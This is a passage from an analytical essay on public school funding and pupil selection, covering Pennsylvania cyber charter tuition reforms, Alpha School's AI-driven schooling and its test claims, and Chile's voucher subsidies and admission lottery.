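The larger problem is that the extra payment is the same for every kind of need. A child who has speech therapy once a week might cost a school an extra $2,000, and one who needs an aide all day might cost an extra $50,000. At the old rate, a cyber charter would have gained $16,750 on the first child and lost $31,250 on the second. It also had a reason to find mild needs among the pupils it already taught, which is the school version of upcoding. The Pennsylvania School Boards Association (PSBA) recommended tiered payments based on need in its *Charter Task Force Report* (2023). Pennsylvania has used tiers since 2014 to distribute new special education money among districts, but it did not extend them to charter tuition.

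### Are the pupils cheap, or is the teaching?

Children who choose online schools are often poor or behind in their work. Ahn and McEachin studied records of nearly 1.7 million pupils in Ohio and found that low-income, low-achieving white pupils were especially likely to choose full-time online schools, while similar minority pupils more often chose in-person charter schools. In Pennsylvania, Mann and Baker found that cyber charter enrolment shifted towards less advantaged districts between 2002 and 2014, and that these districts also lost relatively more money. If the companies had been recruiting by address to earn the highest rates, enrolment would probably have shifted towards more advantaged districts.

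GP at Hand's patients were healthier than average for their age. Cyber charter pupils don't seem to have a comparable advantage, so something else must explain their schools' surpluses.

Suppose the imaginary district would have spent $13,000 on a pupil who is behind in reading, because the child needs small groups and a counsellor's time. A cyber charter receives $12,000 for the same child and spends $8,000. None of its $4,000 surplus is a selection transfer. Taking a pupil who costs more than average would by itself have lost the school $1,000, but it spent $5,000 less than the district would have.

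A company with these accounts receives more for its students than it spends on them, but calling this cream-skimming is misleading because the children would not have been cheap to teach anywhere else. The label also suggests the wrong remedy. If Pennsylvania adjusted tuition for poverty and low achievement, as a health insurance formula adjusts for illness, it would pay most cyber charters more. To reduce this surplus, the state has to bring the tuition rate closer to the cost of online teaching.

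In special education, however, if a cyber charter's pupils mostly have mild needs, its gain on them is a selection transfer in the full sense, because the district also spends less on such children than its special education average. The number of special education pupils can't show whether this happens, because a child in speech therapy and a child with an aide each count as one pupil.

### What the pupils learn, and what the schools saved

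Spending $5,000 less on a child is more efficient only if the child learns as much. At the largest cyber charter, Commonwealth Charter Academy, 9% of pupils met the state's target in reading and 4% in maths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cyber charter reforms are coming to Pennsylvania* (2025). Those rates are very low, but they don't measure the school's teaching, because many pupils were behind when they arrived.

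For a fairer comparison, a 2019 study by CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University, matched each Pennsylvania charter pupil with district school pupils who had the same earlier scores and similar backgrounds. Pupils in online charters made much less progress, which CREDO estimated was equivalent to 106 fewer days of learning a year in reading and 118 fewer in maths. Matching cannot account for why a child went online, and a child who left school because of bullying, illness or a family crisis might have fallen behind anyway. But such differences are unlikely to explain all of a shortfall of more than half a school year, and the Ohio study also found that online pupils did worse than their peers.

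The state's auditor general, Timothy DeFoor, examined the finances of five cyber charters from 2020 to 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that their annual revenue rose from $473 million to $898 million and their reserves from $254 million to $619 million. Reserves therefore grew from 54% to 69% of annual revenue. A rush of new pupils during the pandemic and federal relief money explain part of the increase. The Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General stressed that the schools had acted legally, and blamed a funding formula that is not based on the actual cost of instruction and does not limit reserves. DeFoor was the third auditor general to reach that conclusion.

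Commonwealth Charter Academy responded that its enrolment had more than doubled in the period, and that ordinary school districts held more than $6.7 billion in reserve. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because those reserves equal only about a fifth of the more than $30 billion the districts together spend each year. Still, a reserve is an accounting balance, not a profit, and a school that expects lawmakers to cut its income has some reason to build one.

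### The classroom with one pupil fewer

Suppose 200 of the imaginary district's 5,000 pupils join cyber charters. If they come from 200 different classrooms, each class shrinks by one pupil, so the district can't dismiss a teacher or close a school. At current rates it would owe about $2.6 million in tuition. If it saved $4,000 for each pupil who left, it would still be $1.8 million short, or about $370 for each of the 4,800 who remained. A child who joins a cyber charter after being taught at home adds more to the shortfall, because the district starts paying tuition and saves nothing.

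Some of that shortfall is stranded cost. Bifulco and Reback estimated the fiscal damage in Albany and Buffalo, New York, by comparing what the districts had to pay to charter schools with what they could realistically have cut. They did this under several assumptions about which costs fall when enrolment does. For the 2009–10 school year, they put the net cost at roughly $1,000 per district pupil in Albany and $700 in Buffalo. They traced it partly to the expense of running two school systems in one place.

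Ladd and Singleton applied the same approach to North Carolina, using detailed accounts from districts where charter schools had expanded after the state lifted its cap in 2011. The cost was about $500 to $700 per pupil in Durham, the one urban district they studied, and smaller but still significant in the other districts.

These amounts depend heavily on what the researchers assumed a district could cut. A superintendent can make them much smaller by closing a half-empty school, although that may take years and lead to an election defeat. Neither study tracked spending in a way that would show what districts actually cut, and both mainly covered schools with buildings. An online school draws a few children from each of many places, so the stranded cost is probably higher per departing pupil but lower in any one district. A survey by the Pennsylvania Legislative Budget and Finance Committee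 in the 2010s found that districts with relatively many charter pupils typically reported financial harm, but districts have an interest in reporting it.

Until 2011, Pennsylvania reimbursed school districts for part of the tuition they paid to charter schools. This spread the loss across all the state's taxpayers, but it also gave districts less reason to economise.

### Emails from parents who did not exist

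Charter schools must generally admit any eligible child, and hold a lottery if they have too many applicants. A school can still discourage a family from applying. Bergman and McFarlin tested for this by sending emails from fictitious parents to 6,452 schools in 29 states and Washington, D.C. Each parent asked whether any child could apply and how. The researchers randomly varied whether the parent mentioned nothing unusual about the child, or mentioned poor behaviour, low grades or a special need.

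About half of the schools replied to the ordinary version of the message. Fewer replied when the child behaved badly, had low grades or had a special need. In areas with school choice, district schools were as likely as charter schools to ignore parents of badly behaved or low-achieving children. When the child had a special need serious enough to require a separate classroom, the reply rate fell by several percentage points at charter schools but little or not at all at district schools.

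Because the researchers assigned the children's traits at random, the difference in replies must come from how schools reacted to those traits. It doesn't measure how many real parents gave up, since most can write again or phone. Most charter schools that answered the ordinary email would also have answered one that mentioned a difficult trait.

Research on enrolment has found much less cause for concern. A 2009 study of eight states by Zimmer and colleagues for RAND, a research organisation, found that in most places, pupils who moved to charter schools had earlier test scores near or below those of the classmates they left. Zimmer and Guarino later found no sign that charter schools in one large city were pushing out weak pupils. Denver's charter schools had fewer pupils in special education, but Winters attributed most of the gap to families not applying for kindergarten places and to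 charter schools being less likely to classify a child as needing special education.

These findings are compatible with the emails, because test scores are a poor guide to how much a student costs to educate. A school can have average scores and still lack the two or three severely disabled children who would have taken up a large part of its budget. The families Winters describes are never counted as refused. Some may have expected no help, and an unanswered email would confirm that expectation.

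An online school has even less need to ignore families whose children are expensive to teach. A child who needs an adult at their side all day cannot easily learn from a laptop unless a parent stays at home, and most such families will realize that. But online teaching may suit other expensive children, such as those with severe anxiety or a weak immune system, better than any classroom does.

### The 2025 reforms

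Governor Josh Shapiro proposed a flat statewide rate of $8,000 for cyber charters, which his office expected to save districts $600 million a year. The newsroom Spotlight PA (2025) reports that a House bill went further. It would have saved districts $616 million, half of what they were paying, and made cyber charters return any uncommitted surplus above 12% of their spending. The governor's rate would have removed the whole surplus on ordinary pupils in the example above and ended the reward for recruiting in high-spending districts.

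Act 47, the compromise that lawmakers passed in November 2025, kept a different rate for each district. It lets districts subtract more items before they calculate the ordinary rate and choose between two special education rates. According to King Spry, a Pennsylvania law firm, a district can either add its actual special education spending per pupil to the ordinary rate or multiply the ordinary rate by 1.89. In the table, the imaginary district's new subtractions are worth $5 million, and 40 of its 200 cyber charter pupils are in special education.

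| Rule | Ordinary rate | Special education rate | District's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2024 change | $12,000 | $30,750 | $3.15 million |
| After the 2024 change | $12,000 | $27,000 | $3.00 million |
| Act 47, actual spending | $11,000 | $26,000 | $2.80 million |
| Act 47, ordinary rate × 1.89 | $11,000 | $20,790 | $2.59 million |

The district would choose the multiplier and pay about 14% less than the year before. The legislature estimated a similar percentage saving for the whole state, $178 million on about $1.2 billion. The cyber charters put their loss at $238 million, according to Mon Valley Independent's *Small cyber charter leaders in Pa. raise alarm* (2026). District administrators told Reese (2026), in *Western Pa. school districts tally expected savings from cyber charter tuition reform*, that the change did little to offset their rising costs. The $178 million is also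 less than 4% of the additional $5.1 billion that a state commission estimated in 2023 the state would have to provide to fund every district adequately, according to the education consultancy Bellwether (2026).

The multiplier reduces the gain on children with mild needs but increases the loss on those with severe needs. In the example, it adds $9,790 for each child, so a cyber charter now gains $7,790 on the child in speech therapy instead of $16,750, and loses $40,210 on the child who needs an aide instead of $31,250. The addition is still the same for both children, even though their needs differ. Tiered payments would address both cases but lead to more disputes over which tier a child belongs in.

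Act 47 also restricts enrolment by habitually truant pupils, meaning those with six or more unexcused absences. They cannot move to a cyber charter during the school year unless a judge finds that the move is in their educational interest. Education Law Center-PA's *Act 47* (2026) explains that the cyber charter receives no tuition for them until then. There is a good case for the rule, because pupils can use online enrolment to escape the truancy process without learning anything. But it also keeps some of the hardest-to-teach pupils in district schools, so the cyber charters' average results should improve a little even if their teaching does not.

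Lawmakers made no further cut to cyber charter funding in the 2026 budget. Peter Schweyer, who chairs the House Education Committee, said schools had asked for another year or two to see the effects of the first round of cuts, according to Mon Valley Independent's *Pa. cyber charter funding remains steady as legislators emphasize student well-being* (2026).

### Alpha School asks for public money

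In January 2025, Pennsylvania's education department rejected a proposed cyber charter school that planned to teach with AI, while the state was still arguing over its existing cyber charters. The applicant, Unbound Academy, was connected to Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Austin, Texas. Alpha's pupils spend about two hours a day on academic work with software called TimeBack, which chooses lessons and exercises for each child. Adults called guides motivate the pupils but do not plan lessons, and the afternoons are for workshops on subjects such as public speaking. The chain has about 1,500 pupils on some 50 campuses, according to *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026).

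If Pennsylvania had approved Unbound's application, the school would have received the same tuition as any other cyber charter. If software cut the cost of teaching an ordinary pupil in the imaginary district from $8,000 to $4,000, the surplus on that pupil would have risen from $3,000 to $7,000 at the current rate. The rate would not have fallen as the software became cheaper, because it depends on what the district pays its own teachers. This saving is speculative, however. Most Alpha campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year, so the company has yet to show that its model is cheap.

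The department objected to the plan itself. It found that the application "provided no evidence of sustainable support" and that Unbound lacked the capability to offer a full education, according to Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania denies AI cyber charter school application* (2025). It also wanted better evidence for the academic claims. At least nine states have refused Alpha's model, according to Churchill's *Texas Rejected an AI-Driven School's Bid to Open a Charter* (2026). A board member in North Carolina thought two hours was too short to teach the required subjects, and an official in Utah worried that the guides would be closer to life coaches than teachers. In June 2025, the Texas state board vetoed Valenta Academy, which planned to use the model. One Republican member said he was sceptical of such large gains in so little time.

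Arizona approved Unbound by four votes to three in December 2024, after the school changed its enrolment plan, according to *No Teachers, Just AI* on the AI news site Maginative. It opened in autumn 2025 as a free online school for children of about nine to fourteen. As a charter school, it must accept all eligible applicants.

### Who gets into Alpha, and who pays

Alpha's private schools choose their pupils. In *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, Meyer collected the admission conditions from Alpha's application pages and interviews with its founders. Applicants attend a trial day, must be "functioning within a typical range of ability and independence", and must not have been suspended or expelled from any school. The company also looks for children who are "coachable" and want to come, and its co-founder MacKenzie Price has called an engaged parent the most important ingredient.

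The test scores reflect this. In the autumn of 2025, about a fifth of Alpha's private pupils scored at or below the national median in maths, compared with the half expected in a random group of children. This is not improper for a private school funded by fees, but it matters for a shared budget when public money pays those fees.

In 2026, Texas's new voucher programme, which gives families public money for private schooling, accepted most of Alpha's Texas campuses, a year after the state board refused the charter. The private schools did not have to meet the state curriculum or show that their model worked. A spokesperson for the programme told Churchill that this "wasn't relevant".

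Most pupils in the programme receive about $10,330, which is 85% of what public schools get per pupil, according to Community Impact (2025), a Texas news outlet. That covers the $10,000 fee at Alpha's campus in Brownsville, on the Mexican border. At a $40,000 campus the family must still find nearly $30,000, so the voucher mainly helps people who could have paid without it. If their child was already at Alpha, the state spends $10,330 more and no public school saves anything. If the child leaves a public school, that school loses roughly $12,150 in funding for a pupil who, given Alpha's conditions, probably cost less than average to teach. This is much closer to cream-skimming than anything in Pennsylvania's cyber charters.

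Texas offers more for children with disabilities, up to $30,000 a year. A higher payment should make a school more willing to take them, but it has little effect on a school that rules many of them out on its application form.

### What the test results can support

Alpha's best-known claim is that its pupils learn twice as fast as others. The claim relies on MAP Growth, a test many American schools give several times a year. The test's publisher estimates how many points a typical child with a given starting score will gain, and Alpha says a child who gains twice that many has shown double growth.

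Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, explains why this measure is unsound. The expected gain is a median, so half of all children exceed it wherever they go to school. If the expected gain is seven points and ordinary children's gains have a standard deviation of seven, about one in six would gain at least fourteen points and count as learning twice as fast. For older pupils, the expected gain is sometimes close to zero. A strong reader of fourteen or fifteen might be expected to gain 0.23 points in a year, so a two-point rise, which could easily happen by chance, would count as nearly nine times normal growth. Alpha also rewards children generously for doing well on the test.

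Even by this measure, most pupils fall short. Alpha gave the New York Times internal data, which the newspaper published in October 2026 and Arshad summarises. Only 42% of pupils met the target in both maths and reading. About half of those below high school age missed it in maths. Among the private pupils who had started at or below the national median, 37% reached it by winter. Weaker starters therefore did worse than the rest, though they may conceivably have done better than they would have elsewhere. Randolph notes in *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that Alpha has not released the underlying data to researchers, so nobody can check this.

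Unbound Academy is closer to a fair test because it cannot choose its pupils. Meyer, who works for the education company Amplify, found the school's first-year results in slides its board had made public.

| Pupils proficient on state tests, 2025–26 | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Expected starting level, from the charter application | 34% | 40% |
| Unbound's target for its first year | 60% | 65% |
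| Unbound's result | 10% | 28% |
| Arizona average | 34% | 42% |

Meyer takes this as a sign that Alpha selects successful pupils more than it makes them. The results are bad for a company that thought it could bring its teaching method into the public system without its admissions process. But Meyer acknowledges that the children may have arrived far behind the level the application assumed, as cyber charter pupils often do. Unbound also teaches children at home, whereas Alpha has buildings, guides in the room and expensive prizes. Unbound's failure may be due more to online schooling than to AI. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare Unbound's pupils with children who had the same earlier scores, both at ordinary online schools and in classrooms.

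The evidence that AI tutoring can work is better in other settings. Randolph describes a randomised experiment in a Harvard physics course, where students using an AI tutor prepared by their professors made median gains more than twice as large as those of students in an active-learning class. However, these students had already been admitted to one of the most selective universities in the world, and the experiment compared lessons, not whole schools.

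Alpha also reaches pupils who stay in their public schools. More than 2,600 of them in Texas and South Carolina use its software, and Houston is trying it at two schools. Their funding stays in the shared budget, and the schools have to keep the children the software doesn't help. Good results there would be much harder to attribute to selection than good results at Alpha's own campuses. Houston's superintendent, Mike Miles, still wants AI in his schools, but he told the New York Times that pupils had spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into their other activities.

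## Chile's school vouchers: higher payments for poor pupils and a ban on selection

Texas's new vouchers let private schools take public money and still choose their pupils. Chile adopted the same arrangement nationwide in 1981. A generation later it began paying schools more for pupils who cost more to teach, and after that it banned schools from selecting pupils. The schools involved had ordinary teachers and classrooms, but few countries have tried both remedies for so long.

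In 1981 the military government handed the state's schools to about 300 municipalities and began to pay a fixed sum for each pupil. Private schools that charged no fees received the same sum as municipal ones. *When Schools Compete, How Do They Compete?* (Hsieh and Urquiola, 2003) reports that the payment started 30% above what the public sector had been spending per pupil. Municipal schools could turn pupils away only if they were full. Private schools could reject anyone, and most used admission tests or interviews with parents. From 1994 private schools could also charge fees of up to three times the public payment.

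### The middle class leaves

More than a thousand private schools opened between 1982 and 1985, many of them businesses. By 1988 the private share of pupils had risen from 20% to 40%. Yet municipalities closed hardly any schools, so they had to maintain almost as many buildings with funding for fewer pupils.

To test whether competition had improved teaching, Hsieh and Urquiola combined the results of all pupils, municipal and private, in each of about 150 municipalities and checked whether they improved faster where private schools had grown faster. Comparing municipal scores with private ones would not have shown whether teaching had improved, because the scores also depend on which pupils attend each type of school. Suppose a town's municipal schools have 40 pupils who each score 60 and another 60 pupils who each score 45, for an average of 51. If the 40 stronger pupils move to private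 schools, the municipal average falls to 45 and the private average is 60, though nobody has learnt more or less.

They found that test scores rose no faster in those places between 1982 and 1988, or between 1982 and 1996, and that more children had to repeat a year. In international science and maths tests, the median Chilean pupil did no better relative to 12 other countries in 1999 than in 1970.

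Sorting did increase. Where private schools had a larger share of pupils, the parents of children still in municipal schools were poorer compared with their neighbours. Municipal schools' results also fell further behind the local average where private schools grew most. Hsieh and Urquiola suspect that private schools found it easier to pick good pupils than to teach better, and that parents encouraged this because they wanted good classmates for their children.

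Selection in schools differs from selection in clinics because pupils can affect how much their classmates learn. A healthy patient who leaves a practice takes money away but does not make the other patients sicker, whereas a strong pupil who leaves a school may also reduce how much the remaining pupils learn. When a pupil moves from a municipal school to a private one, the private school gains what the municipal school loses, so total learning may not change.

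The main weakness of the study is that private schools may have opened where public education was already getting worse, which would hide any benefit. The result held when Hsieh and Urquiola allowed for earlier trends in schooling, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out this problem. Later studies by Gallego, by Bravo and colleagues and by Hanushek and colleagues found larger gains from competition. Feigenberg, Rivkin and Yan (2017) write in *Illusory Gains from Chile's Targeted School Voucher Experiment* that those studies provide no evidence that poor pupils caught up to any significant degree. The finding on sorting therefore looks firmer than the finding on average results.

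Hsieh and Urquiola did not measure what each pupil cost to teach, so calling the sorting cream-skimming means assuming that poor pupils need more expensive teaching to reach the same standard. In 2008 the government adopted that assumption by paying schools more for poor pupils.

### Half as much again for a poor pupil

*Targeted Vouchers, Competition Among Schools, and the Academic Achievement of Poor Students* (Neilson, 2025) reports that the preferential subsidy, known by its Spanish initials SEP, paid schools about US$500 a year for each "priority" pupil, on top of a basic payment of about US$1,000. Schools with many such pupils received a further supplement, which was about $100 where priority pupils made up more than 60% of enrolment.

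Roughly 40% of pupils qualify. Most qualify because their household is in the poorest third or belongs to Chile Solidario, a programme for very poor families. Others qualify through a combination of low income, little parental education and living in a rural or poor area. Since eligibility depends on the family's circumstances, a school has much less opportunity for upcoding than a Medicare plan that searches its members' records for diagnoses.

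Schools that chose to join had to stop charging priority pupils fees and stop selecting them by past results or family background. They could not expel a priority pupil for failing a year without first letting the child repeat it. They also had to account for the money, which they could not spend on pay rises, and submit a plan with expected gains in test scores.

The ban on fees made SEP worth much more to some schools than to others. The table assumes that a priority pupil's family had been paying the full fee.

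| School's yearly fee | Income from a priority pupil before SEP | Income after joining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,500 | +$500 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 | −$500 |

In 2007, 78% of private voucher schools charged nothing or less than $500, so most could expect to gain from joining. The more expensive schools, which poor families had found hardest to enter, had the least reason to join. About half of private voucher schools joined in the first year, and 61% had joined by the second.

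SEP also directed more money to schools with more poor pupils, without any pupils having to change schools. Before the supplement for concentrated poverty, a school where 70% of pupils had priority status received 35% more than the basic payment, while one where 10% did received 5% more. This form of risk adjustment has only two payment rates, so schools still have plenty of room to select easier-to-teach pupils within each group. A school receives the same $500 for a poor child who can already read on arrival as for an equally poor child who is far behind.

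### Did the subsidy narrow the gap?

Chilean test scores were flat for years before 2008, then rose by nearly 0.3 standard deviations in four years. Poor pupils gained most. They had scored 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations below the 1999 average, but by 2012 they scored 0.12 above it. Better-off pupils rose from 0.3 or 0.4 above that average to 0.51 above it.

Neilson credits SEP with much of this. He estimated how much each school added to its pupils' scores, allowing for their backgrounds. In 2007 better-off fourth-graders attended schools that were on average 0.31 standard deviations better by this measure than poor pupils' schools, and by 2011 the gap had narrowed to 0.19. Changes in which schools pupils attended would alone have narrowed it by 0.04, and changes in the schools themselves by 0.10. The two effects overlap, so they do not add up exactly to the total, but improvements in the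 schools clearly account for most of it.

His explanation is competition. Poor families are more sensitive to fees and distance, so a school in a poor district could teach badly and still keep its pupils. Once fees no longer limited these families' options and each of their children brought in more money, the school had to improve. Private voucher schools surrounded by eligible families did improve by more than would be expected from their extra income. Municipal schools responded to the money but not noticeably to the competition.

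Other researchers give more weight to the conditions attached to the subsidy. *The Consequences of Educational Voucher Reform in Chile*, by Murnane and colleagues, uses the maths scores of more than 1.6 million fourth-graders, and its findings point to the combination of extra money and accountability for results.

Feigenberg and colleagues also found that the gap in fourth-grade scores narrowed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, but they doubt that SEP did much to improve poor children's learning. Class sizes hardly fell, and an audit found that many schools spent the money on things the law did not allow. The supplement for concentrated poverty rises in steps, so the researchers could compare schools just above and just below a step. The schools just above, which received more money, did little or no better.

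They also suspected that the test results overstated how much the gap had narrowed. Schools needed good fourth-grade results to renew their funding without conditions. Eighth-grade results had no similar consequences, and the gap in that grade narrowed only half as much. After 2008, more poor fourth-graders missed the test. If one poor pupil in twenty is absent, and those pupils would have scored a standard deviation below the rest, the group's average rises by 0.05 standard deviations even though no one has learned more. The poor pupils who took the test also had better-educated parents than before. Their mothers averaged 8.2 years of schooling, up from 7.5, while the average for other pupils' mothers rose by only 0.2 years.

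Eligible pupils at schools that had not joined SEP improved about as much as those at schools that had. Feigenberg and colleagues conclude from this that something other than the subsidy was responsible, but Neilson's model predicts the same pattern, because a school outside SEP has to improve if its neighbours do.

The eighth-grade results and the missing pupils are harder for Neilson to explain. In his favour, Chile's scores in the international tests PISA and TIMSS also rose, and the gap between rich and poor narrowed, although no school's SEP money depended on those tests. It is therefore unlikely that the whole gain came from schools gaming the national test, but poor parents' rising education and income could still explain some of it. Poor pupils probably did learn more after 2008, though perhaps only half as much more as the fourth-grade scores suggest, and not all of that improvement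 can be attributed to SEP.

The two sides largely agree on risk selection, because both found that few poor pupils moved to better schools. As a rough check, Feigenberg and colleagues' data show that before SEP, 69% of the pupils whose mothers had the least education attended municipal schools, compared with 35% of other pupils. In the years after SEP began, the figures were 59% and 28%. Both groups were still leaving municipal schools, and the gap between them narrowed only from 34 percentage points to 31.

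### Places by lottery

The Inclusion Law of 2015 required schools that receive public money to become non-profit, phase out fees for all pupils as public funding rose, and stop selecting pupils. SEP had banned selection only for priority pupils at the schools that joined. The 2015 law extended this ban to nearly every subsidised school and pupil, creating a duty much like open enrolment in health insurance.

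Families now apply through a central admission system and rank the schools they want on its website. A school with enough room must take everyone who applies. If it has too many applicants, siblings of current pupils come first, then priority pupils until they fill 15% of the places, then children of staff and former pupils. A lottery decides the order within each group.

The system assigns places by deferred acceptance, a method in which no place is final until the end. Suppose two schools, North and South, have one place left each. Ana and Bruno both put North first, and Carla puts South first. Ana beats Bruno in North's lottery, and Carla provisionally gets South. Bruno's application then goes to South, his second choice, where he has priority because his sister is a pupil. He displaces Carla, whose application moves on to the next school on her list. The process stops when no rejected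 applicant has another school left to try. A family gains nothing by hiding its real first choice, because a child who fails to get in there competes for the second choice on the same terms as children who ranked it first.

### Segregation after the lottery

The centralized admission system began in one southern region in 2016 and reached Santiago in 2019. This let Kutscher, Nath and Urzua (2020), in *Centralized Admission Systems and School Segregation*, compare areas that had adopted it with areas that had not yet done so. Its effect on school segregation depended on how segregated local housing was and which schools were nearby. Segregation between schools rose in districts with a lot of private education, and a key reason was that better-off pupils moved to private schools.

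Fully private schools take no public money and need not use the lottery. In 2007 they taught 7% of urban pupils, and in 2012 the median fee at such primary schools was about $5,000 a year, so only fairly rich families can avoid the lottery this way. When a child leaves for one of these schools, the public payment does not follow the child to a competitor, as it did when patients joined GP at Hand. There is therefore no selection transfer, and the government saves the money. The school the child leaves must still cover its overheads, and it may lose a strong pupil and a vocal parent.

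Most families cannot leave, yet their schools did not become much more mixed either. In *Navigating Centralized Admissions*, Elacqua and Kutscher use pre-kindergarten applications to examine why the reform had so little effect on integration. Rich and poor families may want different things from a school and live near different schools. Elacqua and Kutscher cite research on similar systems elsewhere, which consistently finds that disadvantaged families give more weight to how close a school is than to its quality.

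A lottery makes a school's intake resemble its applicants, who may include a smaller share of poor children than the city does. Suppose 100 children, ten of them poor, apply for 50 places at a popular school. A selective school might have taken one of the ten. A plain lottery would admit five on average, and the 15% rule would raise that to about eight. Those children would have a much better chance of a place, but they would still make up only about a sixth of the intake in a country where 40% of pupils have priority status.

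This limit would matter more for a school where software teaches the pupils. A lottery is held only when a school is full, and an online school that can add pupils at little cost might never be full. Its intake would then depend entirely on who applied, though distance would no longer keep poor families away.

### Telling the payment from the admission rule

Chile raised the payment for poor pupils seven years before it passed the Inclusion Law, so the effects of the two reforms can partly be separated. The higher payment gave more money to schools that already taught poor children. It did little to change which schools pupils attended, even though schools received half as much again for each priority pupil and participating schools could not refuse these pupils. If refusals by schools had been the main barrier, more poor pupils should have changed schools at that point.

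The effects of the payment and the limits on selection cannot be fully separated, because SEP combined the payment with a partial ban on fees and selection. SEP's limited effect on sorting therefore doesn't show what the payment alone would have done, though it is unlikely to have done more. The Inclusion Law also combined several changes, but its rules on fees and profit applied nationwide, while central admission began region by region. Kutscher and colleagues' comparison therefore comes closer to isolating the lottery's effect than a simple before-and-after study would.

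Neither the higher payment nor the ban on selection can replace the other. If schools admitted pupils by lottery but received no higher payment, popular schools would get pupils who cost more to teach and no extra money to teach them. A school that receives the higher payment but can still select its pupils can look for the poor children who are easiest to teach. Even together, the two policies do little to change which schools families choose or where rich and poor families live.

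### The 2026 bill

A bill from the government that took office in March 2026 would again let schools choose some of their pupils. It would keep the central website but add a stage of "mutual choice" before the lottery, in which schools with too many applicants could fill part of their places by their own criteria. From seventh grade, when children are about 12, these criteria could include marks, according to Puranoticia's *Gobierno presentó ante la comisión de Educación de la Cámara el proyecto* (2026).

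The education minister, María Paz Arzola, says the bill is meant to recognise merit again and reduce the role of chance, according to CNN Chile's *Cámara aprobó reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026). She has a point about older pupils, who may have worked hard for years and then lose a place in a draw. Critics worry that the bill would create two admission systems, Cooperativa's *Gobierno lanza reforma al SAE para que familias "puedan elegir la educación"* (2026) reports. The deputy minister, Daniel Rodríguez, told Carmona (2026), in *Reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE) avanza en el Congreso*, that the bill would improve the existing system, not abolish it.

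La Prensa Austral's *Cámara de Diputados aprobó la reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026) reports that the lower house passed the bill in August by 111 votes to 28. The Senate's education committee approved it in principle in October and sent it to the full chamber. El Pingüino's *Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026) reports that, as a safeguard, that version would require a school using mutual choice to reserve at least 20% of the places in each grade for priority pupils and 10% for pupils with disabilities or permanent special needs.

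In a class of 40, the quota would reserve eight places for priority pupils, while a class that matched the country would have 16. The quota is higher than the present system's 15%, but the present lottery also gives poor applicants a fair chance at the other places, and mutual choice might not. If schools can also rank applicants for the reserved places, they could fill all eight with the poor children who have the best marks and collect the same $500 for each. Only a lottery among those applicants, or a payment that also reflected how far behind a child was, would remove the advantage of choosing those with the best marks.
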